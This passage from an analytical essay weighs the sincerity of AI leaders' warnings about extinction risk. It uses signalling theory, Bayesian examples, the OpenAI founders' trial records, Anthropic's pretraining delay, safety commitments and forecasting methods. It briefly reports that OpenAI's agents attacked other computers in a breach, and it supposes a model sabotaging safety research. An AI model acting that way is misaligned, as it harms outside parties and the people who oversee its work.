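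The heads of two companies that were among the largest beneficiaries of the AI boom spoke calmly about the technology in 2023, though they would have had reason to warn of extinction if such warnings sold AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most large models run on, told the *New Yorker* that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Both apparently thought that sounding calm was better for business. The comparison with AI laboratories isn't perfect, because Nvidia can sell chips to optimists and pessimists alike, while a young laboratory has to convince investors that it will build something extraordinary.

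Leaders of frontier AI companies sometimes seem to describe catastrophic risk more vaguely to legislators than to the public. If Anyone Builds It notes that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy as possible concerns, but left out the threat to human existence he had written about in 2015. According to Capital Brief, he did tell a Senate subcommittee that year that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", a phrase that covers anything from a scandal to extinction. The one-sentence statement on extinction, which he signed publicly that same month, was much more specific.

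AI leaders' incentives have probably shifted over the past decade. A start-up with no product needs attention, while a company with hundreds of millions of customers, lawsuits to fight and shares to sell has more to lose from frightening people. If so, listeners in 2026 should discount leaders' reassurances more than their warnings, the reverse of what the critics recommend. But this is a judgement about motives, and the critics could reasonably answer that fear has not yet hurt any of these companies much.

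### Speaking to several audiences at once

A public statement reaches investors, regulators and rivals at the same time, so the leader can't tell each of them something different. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that this can make the statement either more credible or less.

Suppose the danger is either high or low, and only the leader knows which. In the invented example below, each number is what the leader gains if the audience believes the truth instead of the opposite. A negative number means the leader would rather lie.

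| True danger | Investors | Legislators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Low | +3 | −2 | +1 |

In private, this leader always tells investors that the danger is low and legislators that it is high, so neither audience learns anything. In public, the leader has to give both audiences the same answer, and does better by telling the truth whether the danger is low or high. Farrell and Gibbons call this *mutual discipline*. One of their examples is a firm that wants lenders to think it is rich and its trade union to think it is poor.

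Adding an audience can also make a speaker less honest. Suppose a leader gains 1 from telling government safety testers the truth in private, whether the danger is high or low. If investors are listening too, and the leader loses 3 when they learn that the danger is high, admitting it brings a net loss of 2. The leader will then say in public that the danger is low, so the testers learn less from an open hearing than from a closed briefing. Farrell and Gibbons call this *subversion* and suggest that treaty negotiations might turn into empty posturing if every word were public. AI companies negotiating a joint slowdown could have the same problem.

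Amodei's essay of September 2026 reached all these audiences a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares. If investors dislike danger and legislators respond to it, publishing one text for both made his warning more believable than a private one to either group would have been. But if Serazio is right that investors hear the same words as a sales pitch, sounding alarmed helps the leader with both groups, and speaking in public gives him no extra reason to be honest.

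A leader may also prefer to be vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If the boss reveals who will get it, the other will leave, so a boss who wants to keep both won't reveal the choice. An AI company may similarly employ some people who would quit if its chief executive welcomed AI succession and others who would quit if the chief executive ruled out ever giving AI more authority. The chief executive can keep both groups by making a vague promise that AI will "benefit humanity."

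### Honest leaders who give the safe answer

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that even someone who wants exactly what the listener wants may misreport, for fear of seeming biased. His main example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A racist would also advise against affirmative action, so if the social scientist does, the policy maker will trust her less on every later question. She may therefore recommend affirmative action against her own judgement, even if all she cares about is good policy.

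The same problem arises with views on succession. Suppose a board asks its chief executive whether some AI systems deserve legal protection, for example against needless suffering. She firmly wants humans to stay in charge, but the evidence has persuaded her that modest protections are justified. A successionist would recommend them whatever the evidence. If the board isn't sure which she is, her honest answer will make it suspect that she is a successionist.

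An invented example shows how suspicious a board should be of a leader who recommends protections. Of 1,000 leaders, 900 are pro-human and 100 are successionists. Protections are justified half the time, and leaders judge this correctly 80% of the time. If the pro-human leaders are candid, 450 of them will recommend protections, as will all 100 successionists. The board's confidence that a leader who recommends protections is pro-human then falls from 90% to 82% (450 out of 550). Its confidence that a leader who recommends against them is pro-human rises to 100%.

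Being proved right doesn't restore a leader's reputation for being pro-human. Of the 500 leaders asked for advice in situations where protections are justified, 360 pro-human leaders and 50 successionists recommend them. A leader who recommended protections and was later proved correct is therefore only 88% likely to be pro-human, slightly less than before she spoke.

Morris proved that if advisers care enough about their reputation, nobody learns anything from their advice. Pro-human leaders recommend against protections whatever they believe, the successionists gain nothing by standing out, and the board hears the same answer from everyone. Stronger pressure to prove loyalty therefore makes the answers weaker evidence of it. Morris also found that judging advisers by what they say leads biased ones to moderate their advice and sometimes reveals who is biased. Either benefit can outweigh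 the lost candour, so a board shouldn't necessarily stop asking. But it should expect franker advice on AI welfare or brain uploading if nobody treats the answer as a test of loyalty.

Among people who favour succession, there can instead be pressure not to oppose it. At Faggella's symposium in New York, for example, guests who shared Carson's wish to keep AI as a tool may not have said so.

### What an affirmation of human survival adds

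Suppose leaders are publicly asked one question, "Do you want humanity to survive?" Suppose also that 90% of them are pro-human and 10% are successionists, and that 99% of the pro-human leaders and 90% of the successionists would say yes. These percentages are illustrative, not estimates. Some successionists would refuse to say yes, since, as Krueger told the Canadian committee, various people in the industry have openly welcomed the replacement of humanity.

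| Out of 1,000 leaders | Say yes | Don't say yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-human | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Successionist | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All | 981 | 19 | 1,000 |

Of the 981 leaders who say yes, 891 are pro-human, or 90.8%. Hearing a yes should therefore raise a listener's confidence that a leader is pro-human from 90% to about 91%. Of the 19 who don't say yes, ten are successionists, so the listener's suspicion that such a leader is a successionist should rise from 10% to about 53%.

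*Bayes' rule*, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains the difference. The odds that a leader is pro-human rather than successionist start at 9 to 1. The rule multiplies these odds by how likely a pro-human leader is to give the observed answer, relative to a successionist. A pro-human leader is only 1.1 times as likely as a successionist to say "yes", so a "yes" raises the odds to 9.9 to 1. A successionist is ten times as likely as a pro-human leader to fail to say yes, so that failure lowers the odds to 0.9 to 1.

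A more specific question, such as whether a world of machines without people would be a catastrophe, would be more informative. If 99% of pro-human leaders but only half of successionists would say yes, that answer would raise the listener's confidence that a leader is pro-human from 90% to nearly 95%.

The conclusion about leaders who don't say yes depends heavily on how rarely pro-human leaders decline. If 5% of them declined instead of 1%, perhaps on their lawyers' advice or because they dislike loyalty oaths, 45 pro-human leaders would decline along with the ten successionists, and the chance that a leader who declined was a successionist would be only 18%. Thiel's pause before saying "Yes" is even weaker evidence than a refusal. And once successionists know that declining attracts suspicion, more of them will say yes. If 99% did, the rate first assumed for pro-human leaders, the listener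 would learn nothing from either answer.

### Why silence doesn't prove the worst

A well-known argument in economics seems to justify a much harsher view of silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. *Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding* (Jiang, 2023) illustrates Grossman's version with a manager who is selling a firm worth between 0 and 1. If nobody discloses anything, buyers will pay the average, ½. Managers whose firms are worth more than that will prove it. Buyers realise that the silent firms must be worth less than ½, so they offer only ¼, and every manager with a firm worth more than ¼ now discloses too. The price offered for silent managers' firms keeps halving until only the manager of a worthless firm has no reason to disclose.

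Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who knows more about a product than the buyer does. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should assume the worst about whatever is missing, and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. By this reasoning, Altman's refusal to give a probability of extinction would mean that his estimate is very high.

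Milgrom's argument that silence signals bad news doesn't apply to AI leaders stating their views on risk, because it assumes a salesman who may conceal facts but "cannot misreport them", either because he can demonstrate the product or because truth-in-advertising laws keep him honest. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes such models from those in the tradition of Crawford and Sobel, where the sender is free to lie. A leader who believes the risk is 1% can't prove it, and one who believes it is 50% can say "1%" just as easily. Optimists therefore can't set themselves apart by speaking, and those who stay silent may hold any view.

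Silence can have other innocent explanations. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025) gives two reasons a manager may stay silent even when disclosures can be verified: disclosure may be costly, or the manager may have nothing to disclose. An AI leader's estimate can end up in a lawsuit, and Hassabis, who calls precise percentages "nonsense", may not have one.

Bond and Zeng (2018) argue in *Silence is Safest* that people may also stay silent because they are unsure what their audience wants to hear. A leader who doesn't know whether listeners want to hear "1%" or "20%" risks offending someone with either, and so may stay silent regardless of the true figure. Sometimes the people with the best news keep quiet because they don't need to advertise it. Bond and Zeng cite research finding that the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings, while those rated slightly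 lower did, to stand out from worse ones.

Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning is more useful for documents than for beliefs. A company can let an outsider inspect the original records to prove what its safety tests found, or how its researchers answered an anonymous survey about extinction. If a company is known to have such results, could release them easily and without legal risk, and still refuses, outsiders have good reason to suspect the results are bad.

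## Checking statements against private records and conduct

Leaders sometimes record their beliefs in diaries, emails and notes that they never expected outsiders to read. They also make decisions that require them to give up money or time. Either can be better evidence than a public statement, though private writing is not always candid and a sacrifice can have several motives.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

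Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which reached trial in April 2026, made many of the founders' private records public. One of the earliest is an email Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015, included in the collection *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

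In 2015 Altman was also telling the public that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. His email to Elon Musk is consistent with that, since in it he wondered about stopping AI. But the email was also partly a sales pitch. Musk was a billionaire who had already warned about AI in public, and he and Altman co-founded OpenAI seven months later.

OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit, and said this would free its research from the need to make money. In July 2017, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought they could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, according to emails that OpenAI has published. In September, Musk, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, talked by phone about turning the non-profit into a company. Brockman's notes record Musk saying that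 it should still be "essentially philanthropic", and that they must "tell the story and not lose moral high ground". In the same call, Sutskever suggested that the new company's mission could be to "minimize ex risk" (existential risk) by building friendly AGI, so the danger came up in private too.

The founders also argued about control. OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares and full control, and surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. In an email that month, Brockman and Sutskever objected that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, so it should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become the dictator. They had a personal interest in refusing him, but they could have refused without mentioning dictatorship.

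In September 2017, Brockman wrote in his diary that this was their only chance to "get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", as Fortune (2026) reported on the eve of the trial. In November he wrote that if they said they were committed to the non-profit and then converted it three months later, "it was a lie". In May 2026 he testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, read him the line about $1 billion and asked why he had not given most of the money to OpenAI's non-profit foundation (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026)).

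### OpenAI's objection that Musk quoted selectively

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accuses Musk's lawyers of cherry-picking and prints longer extracts beside the lines they quoted. One of these extracts reverses the meaning of the quoted line. In a court filing, the lawyers cited Musk's phrase about a philanthropic endeavour as evidence that he had insisted on OpenAI's charitable character. In the full notes, Musk uses the phrase while asking how to "transition from non-profit" to some kind of company.

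The longer text helps Brockman less. OpenAI says Musk wanted him and Sutskever to "commit" to the non-profit by giving Musk two more board seats and promising not to quit for a time. They never agreed, so in OpenAI's view Brockman was explaining why he could not honestly make a promise, not confessing to a lie. The entry partly supports this, because Brockman then works out that they could truthfully say they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. But he also writes that "the true answer is that we want him out", and expects Musk to say, correctly, that they had not been honest with him in the end.

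Witnesses and reporters still disagree about what the founders told Musk. According to Fortune, Brockman and Altman assured him at a meeting on 6 November that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, reported that Brockman testified he never made Musk any such commitment. OpenAI also chose which passages to print, and its extracts have gaps. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI accepted the journal as genuine but did not address the entry about $1 billion.

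### Private disbelief, or concern mixed with ambition

These records show concern mixed with ambition. No founder in the passages above treats the danger of AI as a story for outsiders. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman all raised it in private, where admitting that they didn't believe in it would have been easier. They also wanted money, control and freedom from Musk, and Brockman's diary is strong evidence of this because he had nobody to impress.

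The record is much weaker evidence of how likely the founders thought a catastrophe was. Lawyers on both sides picked passages relevant to the non-profit, and a diary entry about extinction would not have helped either side. All the entries also date from 2017 or earlier, when OpenAI had no product and Musk was the only billionaire in the group. The founders' beliefs may have changed over the nine years of success since then.

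Brockman's notes also contain an early version of the second check. After discussing Musk's reluctance to put in his own money or give up on Mars, Brockman wrote that if Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, "then why not?" Musk also treated sacrifice as a measure of belief when he judged OpenAI's donors. He complained that one had given money but never turned up in person, and added, "that's how much these people care about this".

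### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains how governments and AI companies can show their intentions by making sacrifices. It describes four kinds of costly signal, taken from research on how states convince one another that a threat or promise is serious. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines the four more precisely, according to when the sender bears the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost. The examples in this table are invented.

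| Signal | When the company pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to stop training at a stated level of danger |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A new laboratory for safety testing |
| Instalment costs | Later, often in stages | No | A ten-year contract to pay for outside inspectors |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it gets some or all of the money back by behaving as promised | A deposit of $1 billion that it forfeits if it breaks a safety rule |

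Paying a cost is evidence of a company's sincerity only if an insincere company would refuse to pay it. Suppose that being trusted on safety is worth $2 billion to a sincere company, because it plans to work with regulators for decades, but only $1 billion to an insincere one, because its behaviour will soon give it away. Only the sincere company would then accept a delay costing $1.5 billion. But if the insincere company could use the trust to escape regulation and earn $3 billion, it would pay any cost that the sincere one would, so accepting the delay would not distinguish them.

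Patell and Guest reach the second conclusion about states. They ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive state has more to gain from false reassurance than a peaceful one has from true reassurance, so it will accept any sunk or instalment cost that a peaceful state would, and wait. Costs that depend on later behaviour could work better because they make breaking the promise less attractive. But the expected penalty has to exceed the gain. If a company could earn $100 million by secretly breaking a safety rule, and had an even chance of getting caught, only a penalty above $200 million would deter it.

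Two further problems that Patell and Guest describe also apply to companies. In the *power shift problem*, a penalty that looks large today becomes trivial once AI has made the sender far richer and stronger. Forfeiting a $1 billion deposit would matter little to a company that controlled superintelligence. In the *type shift problem*, the sender changes. A company may replace its chief executive, or its chief executive may come to like power. A signal that was honest when the company sent it then predicts little about the company's later conduct.

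### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

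The delay is mostly a sunk cost, because Anthropic cannot get the six weeks back. Announcing it also tied the company's hands a little, because staff could reveal an early start. The security work resembles a reducible cost, since Anthropic pays for it now and recovers part of the expense if the work prevents a theft.

Amodei promised a second measure that comes closer to an instalment cost. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into making future models more capable. The restriction would apply again to every such model, but Amodei called the rule an experiment, so the company can drop it. CSET had counted an earlier Anthropic decision as an instalment cost, when the company held back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released something similar.

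Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure that Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thought slightly too low.

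Anthropic starts one training run 42 days late, but its researchers keep working in the meantime, so the January run can use whatever they discover. The group estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by about 5–7% of the 42 days, or two to three days, which makes it a weak safety measure. The signal isn't necessarily as weak, because its strength depends on what Anthropic gives up, not on what everyone else gains. Still, if the delay sets the whole field back by only a few days, it may not set Anthropic back much further.

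Lifland's group predicts that if Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but it uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent support for that prediction. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) dismisses the 14 days as almost nothing. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog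 near the Grand Canyon, and he now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

Anthropic had recently begun selling shares to the public, and its share price rose about 8% in early trading on news of the measures, as Parekh (2026) noted in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Investors did not treat the measures as a sacrifice. One morning's trading can have many causes, and investors might value a well-run company. But if restraint raises the share price, a chief executive who cared only about money would choose it too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had pointed out in September that the company calling for a slowdown was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help preserve its lead. That criticism applies more to Amodei's proposals for the whole industry than to a delay Anthropic imposed only on itself.

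Anthropic's delay is more informative than OpenAI's pause in the summer because it did not follow an incident. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Almost any company would stop after its agents had attacked someone else's computers, if only because of the legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that such temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

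Outsiders also need to know whether the delay would have happened anyway. A company whose new chips were going to arrive late could call an unavoidable delay a safety measure. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it has an unusually good way to prove that it didn't. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic made this promise in September. The evaluators have since started work. If they confirmed that the computers, data and staff were ready in November, the delay would be much stronger evidence of Amodei's concern.

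### Lobbying that matches or contradicts a warning

Lobbying for a strict law can be stronger evidence of a company's sincerity than a pause, because the company can end its own pause at any time but can't repeal a law that has begun to hurt it. If everyone expects the law to fail, though, supporting it commits the company to nothing.

Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would bind Anthropic along with its rivals. It would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and the longer waiting period, and would let the government block a dangerous model even if the company meant to use it only internally. These proposals match his warnings. Outsiders would check them against what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for in private, including the exemptions they seek and the amendments they oppose.

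The evidence is often too weak to check a leader's statements against his company's conduct. In June 2026 a presidential order asked AI companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the period was reportedly 90 days until lobbying shortened it. This would appear to contradict a leader's warnings of extinction only if his own company had asked for the cut. US lobbying disclosure forms seldom show whether a company did so, because lobbyists have to list the bills and issues they worked on but not which side they took.

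Even open opposition can be ambiguous, as it was when OpenAI, Google and Meta fought California's Senate Bill 1047. A company's counterproposal is more revealing. Suppose a company objects to a 90-day test because a finished model might be stolen during the wait. Proposing stronger security and a more demanding 30-day test would be a sign that it takes catastrophic risk seriously, but only asking for fewer days would not.

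### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing their models, protecting model weights and reporting risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator if it had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it had kept its promise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

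The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% can be right, because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds, so the average could be at most 21%.

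The high scores are less impressive than they look. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Fourteen earned full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Sharing safety information with the government was harder to fake, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point. A zero can also mislead, since a company may protect its model weights well and have good reason to keep the details secret. Wang and colleagues measured what companies had documented publicly, which most of the commitments did not require. They also could not tell which actions the companies would have taken anyway.

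At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies each agreed to publish a framework explaining which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. Eight had not done so by November 2025, including all three Chinese companies that signed, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is one of the few clear failures in the record, because anyone can check whether a document exists.

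The published safety frameworks commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so all the companies could lower their standards together without breaking their commitments.

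These scores measure promises rather than behaviour, and a company with a vague framework could still act carefully. But a vague promise does little to constrain a company, since nobody can show that the company broke it. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) identifies the underlying problem as companies writing the commitments, judging their own compliance and revising the terms on their own.

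The newest promise has similar weaknesses. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of controls and audits at each company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI. A leader who thought the danger was imaginary could have signed it without giving up much.

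### Why continued building does not prove insincerity

AI leaders say that their work might kill everyone, and they keep doing it. Many people find this more telling than all the evidence above, and argue that anyone who believed the work was that dangerous would surely stop.

The argument holds only if stopping would make the world safer, and a leader who expects a less careful rival to step in will doubt that it would. Altman gave this reasoning in one sentence of a May 2015 email, before OpenAI existed. Amodei gave a version of it in September 2026, when he warned that holding back could leave authoritarian states with the technology. People who believe this will keep building whether they put the risk at 2% or 25%. People who care only about money will also keep building, so continued building does little to distinguish the two groups.

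The belief that rivals would race ahead regardless is still open to question. It is extremely convenient for someone with a stake worth $30 billion, and a person can sincerely believe something because it is convenient. It may also be false. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race in which each company puts half of its computing power into research. In the model, if one company alone kept a pledge to go slower, its rivals would cut their share from 50% to 35%, presumably because they would have less to fear from falling behind. The pledge would not last, though, because the company would do better by breaking it. This result comes from an idealised model, not from observing real companies, but it casts doubt on the belief.

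A leader who fears a worse rival also has a principled reason not to give up the lead, even though that would be the most convincing way to show that they don't care about winning. By the leader's own reasoning, it would let someone more dangerous shape the future. In a race where the lead is a few months, six weeks is about as much as such a leader might dare to give up, and about as much as a cynic might give up for good publicity. The two are easier to tell apart when restraint would not help the rival.

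| Situation | Leader who fears a worse rival | Leader who mainly wants to win |
|---|---|---|
| The company's lead grows from three months to a year | Spends most of the extra time on safety | Keeps going at full speed |
| All serious rivals offer to stop, with inspections that would catch cheating | Accepts | Looks for reasons to refuse |
| Researchers find a way to make models safer | Gives it to rivals, including the ones the leader distrusts | Keeps it as a selling point |
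| A proposed law would slow every company and erase the leader's advantage | Supports it | Lobbies against it or seeks an exemption |

The first situation is the easiest to watch for, provided the leader has named the rival in advance. Altman named Google in 2015, and Amodei now names authoritarian states. If a company names a new rival whenever the last one falls behind, fear of rivals probably isn't what drives it. Amodei has written that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The company could publish the dates and amounts, and its evaluators could check them.

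No frontier company has yet faced the second situation, but a leader can prepare for it now. A leader who would accept a verified halt has a reason to fund the inspection methods that would make one possible, and to write down which companies would have to join and what evidence would be enough. A leader who only wants to win gains nothing from making that agreement easier to reach.

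## Ways to draw out honest estimates

Diaries and sacrifices give indirect evidence of what a leader believes. A questioner can also ask directly and try to give the leader an incentive to answer honestly. The standard way to do this works for most forecasts but fails for human extinction.

### Scoring rules and extinction

A *proper scoring rule* grades forecasts in such a way that people expect the best grade when they report what they really believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) gives the quadratic rule, which dates from 1950, as an example. Written as a penalty, it charges a forecaster who reports a probability *q* the amount (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. Someone whose true belief is *p* therefore expects to pay

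*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

Under the Brier score, a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying so, 0.20 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

If the event is human extinction, nobody is left to charge the first penalty or to pay it. A forecaster who cares only about the penalty can ignore that term, which leaves

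(1 − *p*)*q*²

The expected penalty is lowest when the reported risk *q* is 0, whatever the forecaster's actual estimate *p* is. Someone who is 99% sure that everyone will die still does best by reporting no risk. Offering a reward instead of a penalty makes no difference, because forecasters can't collect it if everyone dies.

The rule works better for catastrophes that leave survivors. Let *p* be the forecaster's true estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and let *s* be the chance that, after one, the forecaster is alive and someone still settles accounts. The forecaster's best report is then *ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*). If the true estimate is 20%, the best report is 18% when *s* is 90%, and 11% when *s* is 50%.

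Some forecasting platforms ask about extinction anyway. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. Users who wanted only a high score would have entered something close to zero, so the 5% is informative only to the extent that users had other reasons to be accurate.

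### Betting on the end of the world

A bet can get round this problem if the optimist pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan explains in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He would therefore win even if AI had taken control but left some people alive.

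To find the fair terms, suppose the pessimist receives $1 now and repays *R* dollars if the world survives. A pessimist who puts the chance of doom at *p* expects to repay (1 − *p*)*R*. Ignoring interest, the bet breaks even when this equals $1, so

*R* = 1/(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 20%, the break-even repayment is $1.25. Yudkowsky's promise to repay double would break even at 50%.

Over thirteen years, though, interest matters a great deal. Caplan noted that $100 would double at a real interest rate of 5.5% a year, and he saw the bet mainly as a wager that rates would stay below that. If Yudkowsky could earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129, and the bet would break even at a 35% chance of doom instead of 50%.

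A pessimist who only wants cash can borrow it from a bank, since nobody will collect that debt either if the world ends. Accepting worse terms than a bank offers therefore suggests that the pessimist values the publicity. Greg Colbourn, who took a $250 version of the bet that Caplan describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, was open about this. He also made a €10,000 bet, and in the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* he said that a smaller sum would not have had the same impact. He had offered to bet up to $250,000. A bet of that size is a costly signal of his sincerity, but it doesn't give a precise probability.

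A bet is not a costly signal for a billionaire. Suppose a leader privately puts the risk at 2%, announces 20%, and has to back the announcement with a bet that pays them $1 million now and requires them to repay $1.25 million if the world survives. The expected loss is 0.98 × $1.25 million − $1 million, or $225,000. For someone with $30 billion, that is the same share of wealth as $1.50 for someone with $200,000. A loss large enough to matter would require stakes in the billions, and few optimists could pay that much up front. A leader who understates the risk can also decline to bet.

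### Forecasts that mature sooner

Scoring rules work normally for events that everyone expects to survive. A questioner can therefore ask a leader to forecast developments in the next year or two that bear on the danger, score those forecasts, and ask how each possible outcome would change the leader's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

Suppose a leader puts the chance of extinction at 20%, and the chance that outside evaluators will catch a leading model sabotaging safety research by the end of 2027 at 40%. The leader also says the chance of extinction would be 35% if evaluators catch one and 10% if they don't. These estimates are consistent, because 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%. At the end of 2027, the questioner can score the 40% forecast and check whether the leader's estimate of extinction moves to 35% or 10% as promised. A leader who instead gave 21% and 19% would be admitting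 that the evidence would hardly change their estimate.

Suitable questions already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to predict important events, has asked its panel to predict progress on a measure of how long a task AI can complete (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). It has also asked how much Americans will report losing to cybercrime in 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks a year of such predictions against the results.

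A good record on near events is only weak evidence of accuracy about distant ones. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers to humanity. Some were experts on those dangers, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Those results therefore don't show which group to trust about extinction.

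### Rewards that don't depend on the outcome

Other methods grade people's answers against one another, so nobody has to wait for the event. Dražen Prelec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best known of them in 2004 and called it the *Bayesian truth serum*. It works like this:

1. Each person answers a question, such as "Is the chance of extinction from AI by 2036 at least 10%?"
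2. Each person also predicts what percentage of the others will say yes.
3. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. The score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the typical predicted share.
4. Each person earns a further reward for predicting the percentages accurately.

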